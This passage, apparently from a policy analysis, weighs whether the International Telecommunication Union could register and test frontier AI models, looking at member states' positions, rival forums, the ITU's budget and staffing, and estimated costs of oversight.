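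The Internet Society makes the fullest public case against a larger ITU mandate. It wants internet standards to stay with groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where anyone can take part without paying a membership fee. It argues that wider ITU authority would centralise control over the internet and duplicate work that others do well. For the same reason, it opposed making cybersecurity a priority in the ITU's strategic plan. But it accepts ITU studies of AI if they stay within the organisation's technical remit and do not repeat work done elsewhere.

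The Internet Society has a stake in this because it supports the IETF, which competes with the ITU to write standards. Its argument about duplication is strong for internet addresses but much weaker for frontier models, because no open technical body can require developers to test them. Its concern about who gets to speak applies better to AI, because companies, academics and civil society groups know a lot about testing models but have only a limited role at an ITU treaty conference.

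### What China and Russia want from the UN

China has supported the UN as the main forum for AI since at least 2024, when its ambassador, Fu Cong, called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". At the Security Council in September 2026, China called for shared global governance while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The Xiong'an Vision, a Chinese policy document from October 2026, combines UN-centred regulation with open-source cooperation for developing countries, according to Mills.

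China could gain from this even without a treaty. It has more support among developing countries than in the G7 or the OECD, where it has no seat. Open models and technical help also create customers for Chinese companies. In 2024 Fu combined China's call for UN governance with a demand that the United States drop planned restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. While the United States blocks binding rules, China can support them in principle without saying which of its own models it would let foreigners examine.

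That last point is the main uncertainty about China. Being "not opposed" to UN oversight is much weaker than accepting the sample obligation to notify and test, and China did not join the September call for tougher oversight of powerful models. A specific Chinese offer to notify other governments of new frontier models would be far better evidence. China's extensive work on ITU standards is also weak evidence that it wants a treaty there, because voluntary standards already give it influence without binding it.

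Russia's aims are easier to see in the resolution that a General Assembly committee approved in November 2026. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the resolution's supporters wanted a digital future in which a few states and corporations did not dictate to them.

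Russia has less to lose from rules on frontier developers, since the leading ones are American and Chinese. It is less keen on international rules that might constrain its own armed forces. It left military uses out of this draft and joined the United States in voting against the 2025 resolution on military AI.

The draft passed by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian outlets give 42. It still has to go to the full General Assembly in December. Some governments disliked the procedure more than the content, so the vote is a poor measure of how many want UN rules on AI. It is more useful for showing what a divided membership could do at the ITU. The table applies the ITU's voting rules to the same 183 votes, using the higher number of abstentions:

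| If the text were | Yes votes needed | Result with 79 |
|---|---|---|
| A revision of the Administrative Regulations | 69 | Passes |
| An amendment to the Convention | 92 | Fails by 13 |
| An amendment to the Constitution | 122 | Fails by 43 |

The scientific panel received 117 votes, three fewer than the 120 needed to amend the ITU Constitution in Doha. Many governments did not vote on the panel, and some would presumably have voted yes. But a binding treaty on AI models would be much more controversial than the panel. The ITU's mandate would probably have to expand first, and there is no sign of a two-thirds majority for that.

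### Several venues compete for the same job

The governments that want international AI rules have not focused on one forum. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. If China came to prefer this venue, the case for the ITU would be weaker, though few Western governments would be likely to let a body based in Shanghai set rules for frontier AI. China could also use the new organisation for training and technical help while still arguing for rules at the UN.

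France launched the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November 2026, the day the ITU's conference opened in Doha. It refers to a common responsibility to build advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. Canada issued it the same day as a joint declaration (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The timing may be a coincidence, but leaders who cared about frontier safety were evidently not waiting for the ITU.

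Three weeks later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it through its 2027 G20 presidency.

Of these proposals, Burnham's is closest to the sample obligation, because disclosure and independent checks could include giving notice of models and testing them. The G20 is also a sensible place to try, since it has few members and both host states are among them. But it has no treaty or permanent secretariat, and because it works by consensus, the United States could reduce the compact to general principles or block it. Governments would still need to write any specific G20 agreement into law or a treaty.

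When several venues compete to make AI rules, one can carry on if another stalls, and a declaration in Paris may provide wording for a treaty elsewhere. But competition also lets a reluctant government choose the weakest rules. Smaller countries have to follow all of these talks with the same few officials, so having many venues probably favors the states that host them.

### What do the UN's own officials expect?

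At the July 2026 summit, Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable for now. He instead expected "national frameworks applied globally" and, Stokel-Walker reports, expected developers to extend their company policies to users everywhere. A user in Kenya would then depend on tests that American law requires or that a company chooses to do.

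This is fairly strong evidence about the near future, because Lamanauskas had good reason to promote a larger role for his own organisation. It is weaker evidence about the long term, because he was describing the political climate in 2026, which one election or a serious accident could change. He also did not say that the ITU would be unsuitable if the climate improved.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, was almost as pessimistic at the same event, saying that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to People's Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and neither he nor Lamanauskas can make commitments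 on behalf of any government.

### Two host states or 194 members?

For the sample obligation, an agreement between the United States and China would achieve more than a treaty among everyone else, because the state that hosts a model can act on it directly. In June 2026, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of US government action (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A vote by the ITU's other 193 members could not have caused that shutdown or reversed it.

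A small group can also negotiate faster and share more sensitive information. In 1963, after years of failed negotiations, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks of final talks in Moscow to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They settled the terms without needing anyone else's approval, then opened the treaty to other states, and more than 100 signed it within months.

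But the two host states might agree on rules that suit only themselves. They could exchange notices about new models and tell nobody else, so Australia would still depend on their goodwill to learn about an incident in its own systems. They might also set weak tests to protect their companies. Countries with large markets could push for more, but a country with neither models nor a large market would have to accept whatever the two decided.

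An organisation with many members can sometimes work quickly too. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments negotiated a treaty at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had over 100 members, that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that might affect them. They adopted it that September, and both the United States and the Soviet Union signed. The negotiations were fast because both superpowers wanted a treaty and the subject was plainly within the IAEA's mandate. The ITU currently has neither that shared support from the major powers nor a clear mandate for frontier AI.

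The most promising order would therefore be a deal between the host states, followed by a treaty that other countries can join. The deal on AI incidents is a possible start, though a narrow one. Other governments should press early for a right to hear about incidents that affect them and for terms that would bind a new host state. The 1963 test ban treaty shows why those terms matter. France and China refused to join, and China was still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1980.

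## Could the ITU secretariat oversee frontier AI models?

The ITU secretariat could probably run a register of frontier models, but it could not test them with its current staff and budget. Its engineers are good at checking filings against written rules, but there are too few of them to keep up with satellite filings. Its AI work is mostly events, training and support for voluntary standards.

### What the work needs

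The sample obligation leaves it to governments to make developers notify and test. To check that this happened, and that the tests were any good, an international overseer would need five things:

| What oversight needs | What the ITU has |
|---|---|
| People who can test models for dangerous abilities | Engineers, lawyers and event staff, but no known team that tests frontier models |
| Secure computing | Ordinary office systems and a shared research platform |
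| Access to unreleased models | None |
| Protection for trade and state secrets | Staff confidentiality rules and legal immunity |
| Authority to demand information | Power to query radio filings and cancel some entries |

The ITU's research platform, the AI for Good Sandbox, offers computing power, datasets and models to researchers and companies. Because it is meant to give outsiders access, it would be a poor place to keep an unreleased model. The ITU is also about to rebuild part of its Geneva headquarters. Staff will share desks in the remaining buildings, and the noisiest work is due between October 2028 and August 2029. The ITU could rent secure premises elsewhere, but this would add to its costs.

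Access to the models would be harder to arrange than computing power. The ITU recruits from as many countries as it can, and the United States would be very unlikely to let a Chinese official examine an unreleased American model. The International Atomic Energy Agency partly solves this problem by letting states refuse particular inspectors. An AI treaty could do the same, but if the United States and China each refused citizens of the other and of its close allies, few qualified inspectors might remain.

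The ITU's agreement with Switzerland makes its archives inviolable, so a court could not simply order it to hand over a developer's files. But the same immunity would make it hard for a developer to sue the ITU if the developer's secrets leaked, and legal protections would not prevent hacking.

However well funded, the secretariat could demand information only if a treaty gave it that authority. ITU members have been wary of outside investigators, even for the ITU itself. Since 1982 they have kept a reservation that denies the UN's Joint Inspection Unit the power to investigate telecommunication matters at the ITU. In May 2026, one Council member suggested that the Doha conference consider withdrawing the reservation, according to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026).

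### A budget with no room for a new task

The ITU employs roughly 750 people. Its budget for 2026 and 2027 is CHF 327.2 million, or about CHF 164 million a year. The income comes mainly from governments, as ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025) sets out:

| Source, 2026–27 | CHF million | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 226.4 | 69% |
| Publications | 31.4 | 10% |
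| Satellite filing fees | 29.0 | 9% |
| Sector Members | 28.2 | 9% |
| Other | 15.4 | 5% |

Each government chooses how many "contributory units" to pay the ITU, within limits that depend partly on how poor the country is. A unit has cost CHF 318,000 a year since 2006, while prices in Geneva have risen by 10.5%. If the cost of a unit had risen with prices, the ITU would collect CHF 54.6 million more over the four years from 2028.

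The Council cut CHF 6 million, or about 2%, from the 2026–27 budget. By May 2026, ITU managers had saved half of that amount by using fewer consultants and travelling less. Forty-two staff have left under voluntary departure schemes, which cost CHF 6 million. Governments and other members owed the ITU CHF 37.3 million at the end of 2025, equal to almost three months of spending.

The ITU can pay for its existing work but has very little left for a large addition to it. It ended 2025 with a surplus of CHF 11.44 million, mostly because of slow hiring and one-off income, according to ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026).

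The next four years look much the same. ITU's *Draft financial plan for 2028-2031* (March 2026) proposes spending CHF 647 million, slightly less per year than now. It expects a moderate fall in staff numbers and lists stable funding for AI among the things ITU can't afford. The Doha conference had to settle the final plan, but the final text is not yet public, so the draft is still the best guide. The secretariat had told the Council that it would not propose raising the contributory unit in Doha, and that any later increase would apply from 2032. Until 2032, oversight of AI would probably depend on fees, donations or money taken from other ITU work.

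### One million francs for AI

In 2025, ITU staff inventoried more than 100 AI activities and judged which ones to expand, maintain or end. They found over 40 colleagues acting as "AI curators" for AI for Good, according to the ITU. This is about one employee in 20, but it is little evidence of expertise in testing. Curating a programme mostly means finding subjects and speakers, and many of the 40 presumably do it alongside other jobs.

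The ITU's closest experience to testing is probably in medicine. With the World Health Organization and the UN's intellectual property agency, it runs an initiative that has produced frameworks for assessing whether AI is safe for clinical use. ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026) says that national medicine regulators can adapt the example systems built on these frameworks. This is real assessment work, but a tool that reads X-rays has a much narrower range of behaviour than a frontier model.

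In March 2026 the secretariat asked the Council for CHF 1 million from the previous year's savings for "AI initiatives". In the first version of its request, the ITU said the money would build on an AI Fund created in 2025 and support, among other things, "technical dialogue on ethical and inclusive AI". Several Council members supported it. Others wanted to know exactly how the ITU would spend the money, and why it needed any when outside donors were supposed to pay for such work. Some refused to decide until they had an answer.

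The revised request, document C26/42(Rev.2), was much more specific. It assigned the money to 18 consultants and short-term project staff in 2026 and 2027. They would handle publicity, find sponsors, maintain the online network, work with other standards bodies and help developing countries use AI standards, but none would test frontier models.

The Council approved the full CHF 1 million in Resolution 1439, which the ITU published on 21 May. The Council also told the Secretary-General to report to the Doha conference on how to sustain AI for Good.

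This works out at about CHF 56,000 per person over two years. The Council gave CHF 1.2 million to keep six young professionals for the same period, or CHF 200,000 each, so most of the 18 must be on short or part-time contracts. The request doesn't include everything the ITU spends on AI, since permanent staff and sponsors cover much of it, but it is a fair sign of how much extra funding the members would approve.

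In the same Council session, several members thought a permanent AI fund was premature and wanted AI for Good to stay voluntarily funded. Others replied that relying on donors was unsustainable and unfair to developing countries. For a body that oversees developers, relying on donors would also risk conflicts of interest. Google's charity, Google.org, is already a partner in an ITU project to train teachers and set up AI clubs in schools in five African countries. That seems fine for a school project, but Google's donations should not pay the person who checks Google's safety tests.

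Government donors would be a better source, and the ITU has some experience managing their money. In 2025 its development bureau worked on 106 projects worth a total of CHF 79.7 million, and outside partners supplied most of the new funding. But not all such funding comes from governments or members. ITU's *Extrabudgetary contributions received in 2025* (2026) records CHF 1.95 million from non-members.

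### What the satellite examiners can do

The staff who would be most useful for an AI register work in the Radiocommunication Bureau's Space Services Department. The department costs about CHF 9 million a year, almost all of it for staff. At CHF 200,000 each, that would pay for about 45 people.

Much of their work is calculation. Every radio receiver has some background noise, which engineers express as a temperature, *T*. A signal from a new satellite adds to the noise by an amount, Δ*T*. For many satellites in geostationary orbit, the two governments have to negotiate if

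Δ*T* / *T* > 6%.

Suppose a Brazilian satellite link has a noise temperature of 200 kelvin, and a planned Indian satellite would add 15 kelvin. That is a 7.5% increase, so India has to coordinate with Brazil. If the Indian satellite added only 10 kelvin, or 5%, the calculation would not require coordination.

The examiners work from the figures in the filing and do not visit the factory or measure the antenna. If India understates the satellite's power, they may clear a satellite that will cause interference, which the neighbours will discover only when it starts transmitting.

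Some of this skill would transfer well to AI. An examiner could check that a notice was complete, on time and internally consistent. For example, a developer might report training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 200 days. At around 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, those chips could have done about 1.4 × 10^26, nearly three times as many. The examiner would know to ask the developer about the gap, which might have a good explanation, such as idle chips.

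The calculation can't establish whether the developer had 20,000 chips. More importantly, the 6% rule has no equivalent for measuring how dangerous a model is. Somebody has to test the model by running it, and an engineer who has spent 15 years on satellite interference would need substantial retraining to do that.

The examiners are also overloaded. Filings that governments must coordinate now take about 14 months to process, against a legal limit of four. China's huge filings of December 2025 added to the queue, and another operator then said it would file for a million satellites. The Bureau's director told the Council that the Bureau's resources were right for the era when each filing covered one satellite. The Bureau's software runs on outdated in-house servers, and some of its systems depend on a single person's knowledge.

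The Council responded with CHF 1 million for temporary staff, twice what the secretariat had asked for in March, and CHF 1.3 million toward new software expected to cost over CHF 3 million. New engineers may need up to a year of training before they are fully useful.

The backlog suggests that members would be slow to fund an AI register. Processing satellite filings is a treaty duty that almost every member supports, yet the members let it fall far behind before paying for more engineers. They would probably be slower to pay for a new duty that some of them opposed. The backlog is weaker evidence that the register would process notices slowly, because it might receive dozens a year rather than filings for hundreds of thousands of satellites.

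### How the British institute compares

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, is a good example of the resources that testing requires. In 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million (about CHF 70 million). In December 2025 it reported having tested more than 30 frontier AI systems since its founding, about 15 a year. Its staff and workload may have grown in 2026.

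The institute costs more than 40% as much as the whole ITU, and nearly eight times as much as the Space Services Department. It spends some of its money on safeguards research and on grants to other scientists, so a body that only tested models could be cheaper. The institute has also recruited from leading developers, on pay that is high for the British civil service. The ITU uses the UN's pay scales and would struggle to match what developers offer.

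The British institute gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The law doesn't require developers to cooperate, so even this institute lacks one of the five things in the table. Its access seems to depend on trust and on the developers' interest in good relations with governments.

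An ITU testing team would find it much harder than Britain's AI Security Institute to earn developers' trust. Britain is a close American ally and can give its staff security clearance, while the ITU answers to 194 governments, including the rivals of every country that has a frontier developer. A Chinese developer would have little reason to trust the British institute either, so neutrality might give the ITU a small advantage there. The ITU still couldn't test any models if neither side gave it access.

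### Could the ITU just record other people's tests?

A supporter could reply that national institutes or independent laboratories would do the testing, while ITU staff would check the notices and circulate the results. The ITU already divides its radio work this way, relying on national monitoring stations to measure interference. It also keeps a database where manufacturers can list equipment that meets ITU standards, and it has a procedure for recognising laboratories that test against some of those standards.

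This is a good answer to most of the objections about capacity, because the staff would need no model weights and very little computing power. A country like Zambia, which has no testing institute, would at least receive a record of what others had found.

But the results would be hard to compare. China's existing checks on public AI services cover politically sensitive answers as well as ordinary safety problems, while the British institute concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If both countries reported that a model had "passed", they could mean different things. The form should therefore record which tests the examiners ran, how long they had, whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards, and who paid for the testing.

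Accreditation mainly shows that a laboratory can follow a defined method reliably. Governments have not agreed on a method for finding dangerous capabilities, and F.748.44 does not supply one. Accredited laboratories may also be less independent than they look, because a laboratory that depends on developers' fees has a reason not to be the strictest in the market. For the most capable models, a second test by an institute in another country would be more convincing, if the host state allowed it.

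Sending everything to 194 governments would also be reckless, because a full report on how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack could show attackers how to do the same. ITU staff could send all members a short summary and give the details only to a smaller group, but members would then argue about who belonged in it.

With these changes, the register would be worth having, though mainly as a way to share information.

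### What each version might cost

Suppose that ten developers each release four models a year that need a notice, 40 in total.

If an examiner spent eight working days on each model, including later updates, the register alone would take 320 days of examination a year, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Hiring three examiners would be sensible, so that the work did not stop when one left. The register would also need four people to run a secure computer system, two AI specialists to keep the form up to date, two lawyers and a manager, for a total of 12 staff.

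If the ITU also tested every model, it would need 40 full-time testers, assuming each model occupied four testers for 11 weeks. Another 40 people would write new tests as models became too capable for the old ones, 20 would run the secure computers, and eight would manage the work and negotiate access. Including the staff for the register, the total would be 120.

| Yearly cost in CHF million | Register only | Register and testing |
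|---|---|---|
| 12 register staff at CHF 200,000 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Secure system, translation and meetings | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 108 testing staff at CHF 250,000 | – | 27.0 |
| Computing at CHF 500,000 per model | – | 20.0 |
| Outside experts and secure premises | – | 9.0 |
| Overheads | 1.2 | 18.6 |
| **Total** | **5.2** | **78.6** |

The overheads are based on the secretariat's benchmark for satellite filings, in which indirect costs are 23.7% of the total. The other figures are rough assumptions. Setting up the register might cost another CHF 4 million, judging by the price of the Bureau's new satellite software.

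The testing estimate is fairly close to the British institute's budget, which is some reassurance, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If developers supplied the computing free, the total would fall to about CHF 52 million. With 80 models a year instead of 40, it would rise to about CHF 118 million. AI agents can now run many tests with little human help, so 40 testers may be too many. The cost of the register varies much less and would be around CHF 6 million even with 80 models.

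The register would raise the ITU's yearly spending by about 3%, and testing would raise it by nearly half. If members shared the cost through their normal contributions, a government paying a quarter of a unit would owe about CHF 3,700 more a year for the register, or CHF 55,000 more for both. Ecuador, which pays at this level, asked in 2025 to pay less because of an internal armed conflict, and would have good reason to object to funding tests of American models.

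Developers could pay instead. The fee would be about CHF 130,000 per model for the register, or CHF 2 million with testing, both small beside the cost of training a frontier model. But fee income can be unreliable. The ITU budgeted for CHF 28 million from satellite fees in 2024 and 2025 and earned CHF 16.2 million. This was partly because operators filed for more constellations, for which fees were generally lower, and partly because the ITU can't count a payment as income until it has published the filing. Members also failed to agree on which costs the fees should cover, and referred the question to the Doha conference. A fixed yearly charge for each developer would be steadier than a fee per notice.

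If the United States and China wanted the ITU to keep a register under their own treaty, they could easily pay for it. The United States alone contributes 30 units, or about CHF 9.5 million a year, to the ITU's regular budget. Both countries would probably prefer to pay for testing at home, where each controls who sees its models.
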